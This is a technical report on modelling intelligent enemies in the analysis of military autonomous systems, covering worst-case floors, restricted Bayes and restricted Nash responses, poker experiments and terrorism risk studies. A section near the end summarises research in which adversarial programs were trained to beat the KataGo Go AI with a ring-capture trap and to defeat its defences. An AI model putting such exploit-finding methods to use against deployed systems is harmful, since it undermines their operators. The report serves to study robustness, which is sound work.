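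Their example also shows how easily a modeller can leave out an inequality. It sets an upper limit on the probability that a robot's command works, but no lower limit above zero. They write that the probabilities are fully determined when the uncertainty factor is zero, yet the published inequalities would allow nature to make every command fail, even on perfect, level ground. This omission makes the model too pessimistic. Leaving out an upper limit on success could not make the model too optimistic, because nature would never choose the higher probabilities this would allow, but an inequality that is too strict could.

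### Outcomes that nobody has listed

In He and Parker's interval games, every transition is either impossible or has a probability with a lower bound above zero. Nature can change the probabilities but can't remove a possible outcome or add one. Bahmani and colleagues call interval MDPs with this property *stable*.

The positive lower bound matters a great deal when a mission has no time limit. Suppose a drone waits behind a ridge for low cloud to hide it. If the chance of cloud in any minute is between 0.01 and 10 per cent, the cloud is certain to come eventually. If the range is from 0 to 10 per cent, the chance is 0 in the worst case and the cloud never comes. Lowering the bound by a hundredth of a percentage point therefore cuts the guaranteed probability of getting cover from 1 to 0. With a one-hour limit the difference is small, because the first range guarantees only about a 0.6 per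 cent chance of cover.

Bahmani and colleagues show that in stable models, as in an ordinary MDP, a program can find the states where success is certain or impossible without using the probability values. When lower bounds may be zero, the program has to analyse a game against nature. They tested their methods for stable models on a drone steering through disturbances and a spacecraft following a path, using models with up to 14.9 million transitions.

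For an unknown enemy, the other half of the condition is more worrying, because an outcome missing from the model has an upper bound of zero and nature can never choose it, however wide the other ranges are. Bahmani and colleagues point out that models learned from data are naturally stable, since every observed transition gets a positive probability. That works well for a drone in wind, where a long enough trial will probably show most of what can happen, but an enemy can deliberately keep some of its behaviour out of a trial. Armed forces keep some radar and jamming modes unused until a war so that nobody can record them, and unrecorded modes add no transitions to the data.

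Widening the ranges is a poor way to account for an enemy action missing from the model. The jammer cuts the supply flight's probability of success to 0.3 on either route, but with ranges of 0.05 either way the guarantee is still 0.60. To cover the jammer, all four ranges would have to reach down to 0.3, and the one for flying High past a defence prepared for Low would run from 0.3 to 0.9. It is better to list jamming as a third enemy action with its own range, though this is possible only if someone has thought of jamming.

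A modeller could instead add a catch-all outcome in which something unlisted defeats the mission with probability at most u. The guarantee becomes (1 − u) × 0.65, or 0.585 if u is 0.1. But the enemy chooses whether to use a hidden capability, so u is a limit on the enemy's behaviour, and the modeller can't derive it from test results for the listed threats.

### Ranges on the enemy's choices

An adversary prior gives q, the probability that the enemy prepares against High, an exact value. An analyst who finds that too bold might give a range for q instead. If q is at most 0.3, always flying High guarantees 0.75. No mix does better, because at q = 0.3 flying High succeeds with probability 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.75 and flying Low with only 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.59. Other ranges give:

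| Assumed range for q | Guarantee | A strategy that achieves it |
|---|---|---|
| exactly 0.1 | 0.85 | always High |
| 0 to 0.3 | 0.75 | always High |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.65 | High with probability 3/8 |
| 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.65 | High with probability 3/8 |
| 0.7 to 1 | 0.71 | always Low |

Restricting q to the range from 0.2 to 0.6 excludes more than half of its possible values, but it does not improve on the guarantee of 0.65 that the aircraft has without any assumption about the enemy. This is because the range still includes the enemy's best mix, q = 1/2.

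The same is true of any such restriction. Let v be the game value and e* an optimal enemy strategy, so that P(s, e*) ≤ v for every strategy s of the system. An analyst assumes that the enemy will stay within some set E of strategies. If E contains e*, then for every s

the minimum of P(s, e) over all e in E ≤ P(s, e*) ≤ v,

so no strategy can guarantee more than v. Taking options away from the enemy never lowers the guarantee, so it remains exactly v. A restriction can therefore raise the guarantee only if it leaves out *every* optimal enemy strategy. The argument also covers long concurrent games, because a player who has to keep the other from a target always has an optimal strategy.

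Ruling out some of the enemy's strategies doesn't always improve the guarantee. Suppose intelligence officers are sure that the enemy always prepares against the same route, but they don't know which. This rules out the half-and-half mix, yet the guarantee is still 0.65, because the aircraft has to be ready for the enemy to defend either route.

Any gain over the worst case therefore depends on assuming that the enemy will not or cannot play its best. Raising the guarantee from 0.65 to 0.75 assumes that the enemy won't prepare against High half the time. The evidence that it cannot might be a shortage of launchers, which analysts can look for in photographs. The belief that it will not rests on its habits or its preference for defending something else, and the enemy can change either. If the assumption is wrong, an aircraft that always flies High may succeed only 40 per cent of the time.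 With the range from 0 to 0.5, the 3/8 mix is clearly safer than always flying High, because both guarantee 0.65 but the mix keeps that figure even if the range is wrong.

The range must also hold for each flight separately, and a record of averages cannot show that it does. An enemy might prepare against High on only 30 flights in 100, but choose the 30 with the most important loads. An aircraft that always flies High would then deliver 75 per cent of all loads, as promised, but only 40 per cent of the most important ones.

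## Using a prior while keeping a worst-case floor

An analyst who believes that the enemy prepares against High one time in ten can use that prior without resting the safety claim on it. Officials first set a floor that the aircraft's strategy must meet against every enemy in the model, and the analyst uses the prior only to choose among the strategies that meet it. If the prior is wrong, fewer loads arrive than the analyst hoped, but the floor still holds.

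Hodges and Lehmann (1952) proposed this rule for decisions in general in *The use of Previous Experience in Reaching Statistical Decisions*. Abraham Wald's minimax rule minimizes the largest *risk*, or expected loss. Hodges and Lehmann allowed any procedure whose largest risk exceeds that minimum by no more than a stated amount. Among those, they chose the one with the lowest average risk under a guessed prior and called it a *restricted Bayes solution*. In the supply flight, the loss is a failed delivery. The lowest failure probability the aircraft can guarantee is 0.35, so an allowance of 0.05 means a failure probability of at most 0.40, or a floor of 0.60 on the probability of delivery.

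### Reading the trade-off

If the aircraft flies High with probability p, its average success under the prior of 0.1 is 0.53 + 0.32p. From p = 3/8 upwards its floor is 0.8 − 0.4p, which is its result against a defence prepared for High. Flying High more often therefore raises the average and lowers the floor:

| Probability of flying High | Enemy prepares against High | Enemy prepares against Low | Average under the prior | Floor |
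|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| 0.375 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.50 |

An approving authority should start with the last column, because those figures don't depend on the intelligence estimate. If the mission needs a floor of 0.60, the best strategy is to fly High half the time, which gives an average of 0.69. That average is a forecast and shouldn't be recorded in the file as a guarantee. No strategy can meet a floor of 0.70, whatever the prior.

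A planner who compared only the floors of the two fixed routes would choose the last row, always flying Low, which has a floor of 0.50. Flying High three times in four has the same floor and a better average by 24 loads in every hundred, so caution alone doesn't justify always flying Low.

For a given floor, the choice of strategy depends only on whether the estimated probability that the enemy prepares against High is below or above one half. Below one half, flying High more often raises the expected average, so with a floor of 0.60 the aircraft should fly High half the time, whether the estimate is 0.1 or 0.4. Above one half, it should fly High one time in four, which also keeps a floor of 0.60. The average that the intelligence officers forecast still depends on the exact estimate.

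With more routes and enemy options, we can slightly modify the linear program for matrix games by fixing v at the required floor and maximising the average under the prior instead of v.

### A limit on every outcome

*Beyond worst-case synthesis* is a stricter version of this compromise for missions with many steps (Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues, 2013, *Meet Your Expectations With Guarantees*). It finds a strategy that stays within a limit whatever the environment does, and that also has a good average result against a probabilistic model of the environment. An MDP alone can't provide the worst-case guarantee (Brenguier, Clemente and colleagues, 2015, *Non-Zero Sum Games for Reactive Synthesis*).

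Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues (2014), in *Expectations or Guarantees?*, explain the idea with a commuter who has to reach work within an hour:

| Plan | Average time | Always within an hour? |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 33 minutes | no, because of heavy traffic |
| Bicycle | 45 minutes | yes |
| Train, but after three delays in a row go home and cycle | about 37.6 minutes | yes, 59 minutes at most |

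The car has the best average, but the deadline rules it out. The train plan recovers most of what the commuter would lose by cycling. (The 2013 paper gives 37.45 and 58 minutes for the same plan.)

The algorithm for such problems has three steps:

1. Add a clock to every state, so that "at the station" becomes "at the station after 12 minutes". A state in which the clock has reached the limit counts as a failure.
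2. Work backwards from the destination to find every state from which the commuter can still be sure of arriving in time, whatever the trains and the traffic do. Delete the others.
3. Put the probabilities into what is left. The result is an MDP, and a standard solver finds the plan with the lowest average time.

After step 2, no remaining plan can miss the deadline, so step 3 optimizes only the average. The clock multiplies the number of states by 61 for a limit of 60 minutes, and by 3,601 if the same limit is counted in seconds. The running time is *pseudo-polynomial*, meaning it grows with a fixed power of the limit itself rather than of the number of digits in it. Bruyère and colleagues proved the problem NP-hard, so a much faster general method probably doesn't exist.

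The best plan also needs memory, which neither the worst-case problem nor the average-case problem needs on its own. One of the games in Bruyère and colleagues' proofs shows why. Suppose a traveller has to arrive in under 13 minutes. A safe route takes 6 minutes. A short cut takes 2 minutes per attempt, and half the time it leads back to the start. If the traveller tries the short cut up to three times before falling back on the safe route, the trip takes 4.25 minutes on average and 12 at worst. A fourth failure would raise the total to 14 minutes, so the traveller has to count attempts. The number of attempts to count grows in proportion to the time limit.

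The limit holds even if an opponent closes the shortcut every time. Bruyère and colleagues also let the probabilistic model assign probability zero to a move that the game allows, because some moves may come only from a hostile opponent. This is useful for an unknown enemy because the prior can leave out a jammer that nobody has seen in use, and the limit still covers it if the game includes it.

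If a system runs indefinitely and is judged by its average result per step, it can sometimes keep a worst-case floor and still average as close as one likes to what it would get without the floor. It follows the best average-case strategy for a long stretch and keeps a running total. If the total is too low at the end, it switches to the worst-case strategy until it has made up the loss, and then starts again. Longer stretches make a shortfall exponentially less likely, while the time needed to recover grows only polynomially. A patrol that gathers pictures for months could work this way, but the method doesn't cover losses that can't be made up, such as an aircraft being shot down.

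Like the pure worst-case model, this kind of limit must hold in every outcome, including those caused by chance, so it would reject every strategy for the supply flight. The floor of 0.60 is a probability, so it allows up to four flights in ten to fail. Weapons have requirements of both kinds. "Always keep enough fuel to leave the area" suits a strict limit, while "reach the target" can only be given a minimum probability.

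### An opponent who mostly follows the model

*Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) presents a method, developed for computer poker, that allows for chance and hidden information. The method assumes that the opponent follows a known model with some fixed probability and is otherwise free to do anything. In the paper's example, a player who has studied an old version of a poker program expects the new version to play 75 per cent of hands in the same way and wants protection against whatever it does in the other 25 per cent.

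A *restricted Nash response* is the player's equilibrium strategy against this partly free opponent. To compute it, the analyst adds a hidden chance event at the start of the game that decides whether the opponent must follow the model. The usual algorithms can then solve the modified game.

Let e be the free share, the probability that the enemy ignores the model. In the supply flight, the model has the enemy preparing against High one time in ten. If the aircraft always flies High, the enemy's best use of its freedom is to prepare against High, so it does so with probability 0.1(1 − e) + e in total. The aircraft's success probability is then

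0.85 − 0.45e.

With e = 0.2 this gives 0.76. At e = 4/9, or about 0.44, it falls to 0.65, which the 3/8 mix guarantees with no assumption about the enemy, so the mix is better for any larger e. The free share in effect limits how often the enemy prepares against High, and this limit stops helping once it reaches one half, the frequency in the enemy's best mix.

The 0.76 holds only if the enemy follows the model on four flights out of five, so it is not a floor. An aircraft that always flies High has a floor of 0.40, whatever value of e the analyst used to choose that strategy.

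Johanson and colleagues proved, however, that no strategy with an equal or better floor does better against the model than a restricted Nash response. Suppose one did. Against the same partly free opponent, it would do better whenever the opponent followed the model, and no worse the rest of the time, because the opponent was already using its freedom to hold the restricted Nash response to its floor. The restricted Nash response would then not have been the best reply to that opponent. Every restricted Nash response is therefore also a restricted Bayes solution for its own floor.

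In a game as small as the supply flight, the free share is a clumsy way to choose a compromise, because the solution jumps from always High to the 3/8 mix as e passes 4/9. The strategies in between, such as flying High half the time, are solutions only at exactly 4/9, where they all tie. Setting the floor directly is simpler. Poker has so many decisions that the strategy changes in much smaller steps, and Johanson and colleagues found that giving up a little of the gain against the model often greatly reduced the possible loss.

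Before solving anything, an analyst can also work out how much a given free share puts at risk. Milec, Kubíček and Lisý (2021), in *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games*, give a bound that, for a game solved exactly, comes to

loss ≤ gain × (1 − e)/e.

The "gain" is how far the result against the model exceeds the game value, and the "loss" is how far the floor falls below that value. The bound holds because the player could always play a strategy that guarantees the game value, so a restricted response must do at least that well against the partly free opponent. For always High, the gain is 0.85 − 0.65 = 0.20 and the loss is 0.65 − 0.40 = 0.25, which equals the bound at e = 4/9. When the free share is one half, the loss cannot exceed the gain.

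### The poker results

Johanson and colleagues tested the method on two-player limit Texas hold'em. They measured winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand, a scale on which a player who folds every hand loses 750. They first built a best response to each of seven poker programs, typically from five million observed hands. They then built a restricted Nash response to each, with the free share chosen so that the worst possible opponent could push it only about 100 below the game value in the simplified version of poker used for the calculation. Every response played all seven programs, as well as a program close to equilibrium. For five of the seven, the results were:

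| Program modelled | Best response, against that program | Best response, average against all eight | Restricted response, against that program | Restricted response, average against all eight | Near-equilibrium program, against that program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −129 | 85 | 43 | 36 |
| PsOpti6 | 330 | −14 | 234 | 57 | 123 |
| A60 | 2,170 | −142 | 582 | 78 | 93 |
| A80 | 1,048 | −148 | 293 | 46 | 41 |
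| S2298 | 33 | 2 | 31 | 54 | 17 |

The best response to A60 won 2,170 per hand against A60 but lost 701 per hand to A80, almost as much as a player loses by folding every hand. A60 was a weak program, yet it beat all six best responses that Johanson and colleagues had built for other opponents. No restricted response lost more than 45 per hand.

Two of the programs, S1239 and S1399, differed only in how long their designers had run the same algorithm. Against S1239, the best response to S1239 won 106 per hand and the best response to S1399 won 75. The restricted response to S1239 won 111 against the same program, and the restricted response to S1399 won 105. An air defence that has received a minor software update poses much the same problem, and in this test a restricted response lost very little from modelling the older version.

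The restricted responses' averages are less impressive. The near-equilibrium program, which used no opponent model, averaged 56 against the same eight opponents, higher than three of the seven restricted responses. The method helps when the model somewhat resembles the actual opponent, and otherwise it mainly limits losses.

Johanson and colleagues also tested opponents they had not modelled. They gave a program four responses and let it choose among them based on its results so far in matches of 1,000 hands. Against two programs from a poker competition, a program choosing among restricted responses won more than the near-equilibrium program did, while one choosing among best responses did badly. This is encouraging for the use of restricted responses against unfamiliar enemies, but an air force cannot fight the same battery a thousand times to learn which response works.

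### Trusting the model only where there is evidence

Using a single free share assumes that the model is equally reliable in every situation, which can work badly when the model comes from limited observations. *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* (Johanson and Bowling, 2009) showed that, with fewer than 100,000 observed games, trusting the model more made the response easier to beat and less successful against the program it was meant to exploit.

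The source of the data also mattered. A million games of the program playing against itself were useless for this purpose because its strategy kept it out of some situations, and the model's predictions for those were only guesses. Games against an opponent that never folded and bet at random worked much better because they forced the program into many more situations. Records of an enemy's own exercises may have the same defect as the self-play data.

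Johanson and Bowling's remedy, the *data-biased response*, gives each decision point its own free share. In one version this is s/(s + n), where n is the number of observed opponent actions at that point and s is a constant. With s = 1, the free share is one half after one observation and one tenth after nine. Where there are no observations, the opponent is completely free and the analysis assumes the worst case. A separate cap can limit the weight given to the model at every decision point.

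This version has a Bayesian justification because it maximises the result under the least favourable prior in a set, where each prior counts for at most s imaginary observations. In the supply flight, suppose that the enemy has prepared against Low in nine of the last ten weeks. The least favourable prior adds s imaginary weeks in which the defence is prepared against High. This raises the estimated probability of that defence from 1/10 to (1 + s)/(10 + s), which reaches one half at s = 8. For an analyst whose doubts weigh less than eight weeks of contrary records, the best choice is to send the aircraft High every time. For one with stronger doubts, it is the 3/8 mix.

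In the poker tests, the versions that needed several observations before fully trusting the model stopped fitting the model's errors, even without a cap. With only 100 or 1,000 observed games, the response could gain very little, but with a cap it also became only slightly easier to beat.

For a military enemy, the formula's main weakness is that it counts every observation, whether or not it is relevant. A fixed poker program plays every hand by the same rules, but an enemy may hold back against routine flights. After a thousand quiet weeks, the free share with s = 8 would be below one per cent, even if none of those weeks had included a flight worth stopping.

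### Larger games and repeated encounters

All these methods solve the whole game before play begins, which is impossible for very large ones. Milec and colleagues compute a restricted response during play instead. Their program looks a few moves ahead and uses an estimate of the value of everything beyond. In Leduc hold'em, a miniature form of poker, it gained more than twice as much against weak opponents as the best equilibrium strategy could, while its own possible losses stayed close to zero. With a free share of one half, the possible loss was rarely even a tenth of the gain, although the bound allows it to equal the gain. (The paper also reports a large win against SlumBot, a well-known poker program, but that was for a pure best response with no floor.)

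The main difficulty is keeping track of the floor, because the standard techniques for solving a game piece by piece assume that the player never makes its own strategy worse, and exploiting a model requires doing so. In one example where the true result was −3, one technique gave −3.5, which overestimates the loss and so misses opportunities to exploit the opponent, and another gave −2, which underestimates the loss and breaks the safety claim. Milec and colleagues therefore keep every part of the game that the program has already solved and add it to each new calculation. The total work grows with the square of the game's length, which they consider acceptable for poker but infeasible for a long game such as Stratego. Errors in the estimated values also weaken the guarantee, and against near-perfect opponents the possible loss sometimes exceeded the gain.

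*Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) addresses another shortcoming, that the estimate of the later game doesn't use the opponent model. A program that looks three moves ahead therefore can't plan for a mistake the opponent is known to make on the tenth.

If the two sides meet repeatedly, the player can risk what it has already won. As *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* summarises it, Ganzfried and Sandholm's method tracks the profit from the opponent's mistakes and risks at most that amount. The supply flight produces no such profit, because the 3/8 mix earns the same 0.65 even when the enemy makes mistakes. *Best of Both Worlds* (2025) leaves open how far a player can combine such safety with exploitation when the opponent adapts, as enemies in war normally do.

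### What the floor still depends on

The free share is also an assumption about the enemy, and it is no easier to justify than the prior. Past averages can't show that the enemy will follow its habits on at least 56 per cent of future flights. Treating e as the probability of meeting an enemy type that doesn't follow the model makes it a prior over types, which needs its own evidence.

An evaluator can avoid having to defend a particular value of e by using e only to generate candidate strategies. The analyst tries several values, fixes each resulting strategy and computes its floor in the original game, where the enemy can play any strategy. Officials then choose among the candidates by their floors, which are valid whichever value of e produced them. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) builds this check into a program that models its opponent. The program generates a restricted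 response, measures the response's possible loss by computing the opponent's best reply in the original game, and controls how much of that loss it accepts.

The measured floor still covers only the enemy actions in the model, and adding a missing action can create a new problem. Once the model includes the jammer, which cuts success to 0.30 on either route, every strategy has the same floor, so a floor requirement can't rule any of them out. The choice then depends only on the prior, and the best strategy is to fly High every time. This leaves the aircraft with less protection than it could have against a defence prepared for High. The solution is to set a separate floor for each enemy action, for example 0.60 against either preparation and 0.30 against jamming. Flying High half the time is then again the best strategy under the prior. The linear program already contains one condition for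 each enemy action, so the calculation is no harder, but officials have to decide how much protection they want against each threat.

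## How much a wrong prior can cost

With a prior of 0.1 and no required floor, the best strategy for the supply flight is to fly High every time, and the forecast is that 85 per cent of the loads will arrive. The case against relying on such a forecast is that the real figure can fall to the strategy's floor, here 40 per cent. The argument has four premises:

1. The forecast holds only if the enemy behaves as the prior assumes.
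2. The enemy gains when the forecast fails.
3. The enemy can learn or guess what the weapon usually does.
4. The enemy has the means to act on what it has learned.

If all four are true, the enemy will end up preparing against High every time. The first is true of any enemy, because an average changes when its weights change. The other three are factual claims, and each is false for some enemies.

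### What the enemy wants, knows and can do

Even the first premise matters less for some strategies than for others. An error of 0.1 in the prior lowers the payoff from always flying High by only 0.05, and it cannot lower the payoff from the 3/8 mix at all.

The enemy's aims affect the direction of the error. An enemy with no interest in supply flights may still move its launchers, but it will hurt the aircraft only by accident. An enemy that wants to shoot the aircraft down will make the error as harmful as it can. An appendix on smallpox in a National Academies report calls the zero-sum model "at best an approximation" for terrorism, because the two sides probably value wins and losses differently. The goals of an air-defence crew and the operators of the aircraft it is trying to shoot down are closer to opposite, though the crew may also have something else to protect.

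If the enemy can learn the defender's prior, the prior's accuracy depends on how the enemy responds to it. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) describes a defender whose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who knows the ranking avoids the top two, because the defender has probably prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they probably wouldn't work. It therefore carries out the third. The ranking is then wrong however good the experts are. If the attacker instead tries whatever the experts think most likely to succeed, any ranking proves correct, even a random one.

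Keeping the forecast secret doesn't solve the problem. In another of their examples, an attacker can try attack A, which works with probability 0.3, or attack B, which works with probability 0.6. A successful attack on an unprotected target kills a million people. The defender can protect one target heavily, cutting the deaths there to 100,000, or protect both lightly, cutting the deaths at either to 200,000. B is the attacker's obvious choice, so the defender forecasts B with certainty.

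But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. Four times in ten it learns that B would fail, and it tries A instead. The average number of lives saved is:

| Defender's plan | Attacker can't research B | Attacker can research B |
|---|---|---|
| Protect B heavily | 540,000 | 540,000 |
| Protect both lightly | 480,000 | 576,000 |

The defender's estimates of 0.3 and 0.6 are correct in both columns. The forecast is wrong in the second column because it predicts the attacker's choice from the defender's knowledge instead of the attacker's. Brown and Cox accept that the forecast is right if research could change the attacker's estimates only slightly. On their numbers, lightly protecting both targets is better when the probability that the attacker can do the research exceeds 5/8. That probability is still a prior, but it is about what the attacker can do rather than what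 the attacker will choose.

Knowledge also doesn't help an enemy that can't act on it. The enemy may lack a launcher that reaches High, the money to buy one, or the time to move one. A battery that takes a week to relocate can't adapt to an aircraft that flies for only three days. Limits like these are the best reason to trust a prior, but an analyst who has evidence of them can restrict the enemy's actions in the model instead. If the enemy can only prepare against Low, flying High guarantees 0.90 and the analyst doesn't need a prior. The prior matters only for things the enemy could do but probably won't, which is where the argument against using one is strongest.

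### Small errors over many steps

The supply flight contains a single enemy decision. A long engagement contains many, and small errors in the prior can accumulate.

The *total variation distance* between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. If the prior gives the enemy a 0.10 chance of preparing against High and the real chance is 0.12, the distance is 0.02. Suppose that the modelled and the real enemy differ by at most d at each of T steps, whatever has happened before. The largest possible shift in the success probability then follows in three steps:

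1. Two distributions at distance d agree on all but a share d of their probability. One can therefore imagine drawing the modelled action and the real action together, so that they are the same with probability at least 1 − d.
2. While the actions match, and chance events turn out the same way, both engagements are in the same state, so the same reasoning applies to the next step. They stay identical for all T steps with probability at least (1 − d)ᵀ.
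3. The mission can succeed in one engagement and fail in the other only if the two have separated. The success probabilities therefore differ by at most 1 − (1 − d)ᵀ.

*On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence* (2017) proves this bound for Markov chains, which is what a game becomes once both strategies are fixed. The bound is also tight, so no smaller one would hold for every model. It gives:

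| Error per step (d) | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.87 |
| 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The prior would have to be accurate to about 0.001 at every step to keep the possible shift over 50 steps below 0.05. Few records of an enemy's behaviour would contain enough observations for that, since even telling a frequency of 0.50 from 0.52 takes about 2,500.

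The shift reaches the bound only when a single unexpected action decides the mission. Suppose a drone must survive 50 steps, and at each step the enemy has a 0.02 chance of firing a missile that the model leaves out. The model gives a survival probability of 1, but the true probability is 0.36. Less damaging actions cause smaller shifts. In a single supply flight, for example, an error of 0.02 lowers the success rate of flying High by only 0.01.

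Repeated crossings also magnify an error. If the aircraft has to make five crossings, and each succeeds independently with the same probability, the chance of completing all five is:

- 0.44 at 0.85 per crossing, as the prior predicts for always flying High
- 0.12 at 0.65, which the 3/8 mix guarantees
- 0.01 at 0.40, if the enemy has adapted to an aircraft that always flies High

The mix gives up almost three quarters of the predicted chance, but against an enemy that has adapted it does eleven times better.

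### Searching for the best strategy

A wrong prior does more harm when an algorithm has used it to search for the highest-scoring strategy. The search favours strategies for which the prior makes the enemy look weak, and some of these score well only because the prior is wrong about them.

This happens even if the enemy does nothing clever. Suppose there are five routes, and the enemy defends each with probability 0.3. Intelligence officers estimate each probability separately, and each estimate is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.4. The estimates are right on average, but the planner picks the route with the lowest one. The lowest estimate is 0.2 unless all five are 0.4, which has a 1 in 32 chance of happening. The planner therefore nearly always expects a 0.2 chance that the chosen route is defended, when the true chance is 0.3. A model checker compares far more than five options, because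 the number of possible strategies multiplies with every state in which the system has a choice. It therefore has many more chances to choose a strategy whose risk has been underestimated.

An adaptive enemy makes this worse, because the aircraft keeps using the route that looks safest. The best responses in the poker tests had a similar weakness.

### Bioterrorists as chance and as opponents

*Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis* (Parnell, Smith and Moxley, 2009) compares the two ways of modeling an enemy on a bioterrorism problem, using notional data. The standard method, *probabilistic risk analysis*, was developed for hazards such as engineering failures. Applied to terrorism, it multiplies the probability of an attack by the probability that the attack succeeds and by the damage it would do. The paper's alternative is a *defender-attacker-defender* model, in which the defender prepares,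 the attacker chooses an attack based on what it knows, and the defender responds. In this report's terms, that is a turn-based stochastic game with three moves.

Parnell gave the main result in Newswise's *Risk Analysts Propose New Ways to Assess Terrorist Risk*. Treating the adversary's decisions as chance, he said, "can provide a different risk ranking and may underestimate the risk". With notional data, the size of the change would reveal little about real attacks, but simple arithmetic explains its direction. An average over the attacker's options can't be higher than the worst of them, so if the attacker picks the worst one, a model that averages will never overstate the risk. (If the attacker wants something other than the greatest damage, the average can be too high as well as too low.)

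Both effects appeared in the supply flight example. When the enemy could choose how to prepare, the risk of flying High rose from 0.15 to 0.60, and Low became the safer route.

An attacker can also choose when to act. Brown and Cox point out that a patient attacker waits for a day when the attack is likely to succeed. Averaging the probability of success over all days will then give an estimate that is too low, even if the estimate for each day is correct.

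Parnell and colleagues still wanted to use probabilities for the adversary's capabilities, the weaknesses of possible targets and the consequences of an attack. This division is close to the one in Harsanyi's games, which assign probabilities to the enemy's type but not to its actions. A National Academies committee also advised the US Department of Homeland Security to model terrorists as intelligent adversaries.

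### Go programs

The clearest experimental evidence comes from the board game Go. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learns mainly by playing against itself, so nearly all its opponents play as it does. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained only to beat KataGo. The new program won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo running at superhuman strength, though amateurs can easily beat the new program.

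The attacker wins by setting a trap rather than by playing Go well. It gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, then captures the ring, which KataGo has wrongly evaluated as safe. Human experts learned to do the same without a computer's help.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences, first against the original attack and then against attackers trained specifically to beat the improved program:

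| Defence | Games won by the original attack | Games won by a new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra practice on positions typical of the attack | 0% | 92% |
| Nine rounds of alternately training attacker and defender | a few per cent at most | 90% |
| A different type of neural network, a vision transformer | 2.5% | 78% |

The new attack on the first defence took 8 per cent as much computing as the defence itself, and the one on the second took 26 per cent. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring. The differences were minor to a human player and hardly changed how difficult the attack was to stop. One attack on the first defence was entirely new. It led KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the rules then stopped it from recapturing.

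The nine-round experiment resembles an approval process that tests a weapon against every known countermeasure. The final defender reliably beat all eight earlier attackers, but the ninth could still beat it. Tseng and colleagues found that stopping any fixed attack took little computing, but finding new attacks to train against took 18 times as much computing as the defence.

More computation before each move helped the defender but did not fully protect it. Against the nine-round defender, one new attacker won 81 per cent of games when the defender used 512 search steps per move, but only 4 per cent when it used 4,096. Another new attacker still won 42 per cent at 65,536 steps. A weapon that has to act within milliseconds would be nearer the low end of that range.

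These attackers could query a fixed copy of the program as often as they liked, an advantage that an enemy may lack. An enemy running an air defence would get this access only by capturing or stealing the weapon's software. It could practise on a similar system instead, though perhaps with much less success. The original attack, which was not trained against the vision transformer, won 2.5 per cent of its games against it.

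The results are also about learned software in a game far too large to solve, so nobody can calculate a program's floor. If a model checker has computed the strategy, an evaluator can calculate its floor and find this kind of weakness before an enemy does, provided the model includes the enemy's actions.

The latest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked, from May 2024, lost 56 per cent of its games to a new version of the ring attack even when it used 65,536 search steps. It is unclear how well the networks of 2025 and 2026 would resist a new attacker. For future work, Tseng and colleagues suggested training against many more attacks, using training methods designed to find such weaknesses automatically, or letting the defender keep learning while an attacker probes it.

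### When the worst case is too bad

An analyst who is afraid of leaving something out can keep adding enemy actions until the guarantee is useless. Suppose someone adds a laser that destroys any aircraft on either route. The value of the supply flight and the floor of every strategy fall to zero. A reinforced aircraft that would have raised the value from 0.65 to 0.75 also scores zero, so no aircraft passes and officials can't tell which to buy.

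Assigning the laser a probability makes the two aircraft comparable again. If the enemy has the laser with probability 0.05, the old aircraft scores about 0.62 and the reinforced one about 0.71. The reinforced aircraft scores higher at any probability below 1, so choosing between them doesn't require defending the 0.05, though citing the 0.71 to support approval does. A prior is therefore often more trustworthy for ranking weapons than for approving one, as long as the uncertain threat affects all the candidates alike.

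But a worst-case analysis doesn't have to allow every imaginable action. Directive 3000.09 asks only about "realistic and practicable" countermeasures, and the laser may be neither. Brown and Cox recommend looking for the worst case among the enemy behaviours that fit what the defender knows. In their two-attack example, the attacker may be able to research neither attack, only B, or both, in which case it chooses A if both would work. The average number of deaths would be:

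| Defender's plan | Can research neither | Can research B | Can research both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect B heavily | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Protect both lightly | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

The cautious plan is to protect both targets lightly. It results in 60,000 more deaths if the attacker can learn nothing, and 198,000 fewer if the attacker can research both attacks. This worst case is useful because the attacker still has only two attacks and known odds.

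### Finding out in time

Those who favour priors can also point out that a wrong one doesn't have to stay in use. Suppose the forecast is 0.85 but the real success rate is 0.40. A lost load is four times as likely at 0.40 as at 0.85, so each loss multiplies the odds in favour of 0.40 by 4. Each delivery multiplies them by 0.40/0.85, or about 0.47. In natural logarithms, the average gain per crossing is

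0.6 × ln 4 + 0.4 × ln 0.47 ≈ 0.53.

Odds of 20 to 1 require a total of ln 20, or about 3.0, which takes about six crossings on average. By then the enemy has stopped between three and four loads, whereas the forecast implied about one. It may take longer, since after exactly six crossings the evidence has reached 20 to 1 in only 54 per cent of cases.

Smaller changes are much harder to notice. If the enemy prepares against High three times in ten instead of one time in ten, the success rate falls to 0.75, and it takes about 90 crossings to collect the same evidence. Observing the defence directly is faster than counting losses, and would reveal this smaller change in about 20 flights. If the enemy has switched completely to preparing against High, two sightings are enough, because under the prior both would show that defence only one time in a hundred.

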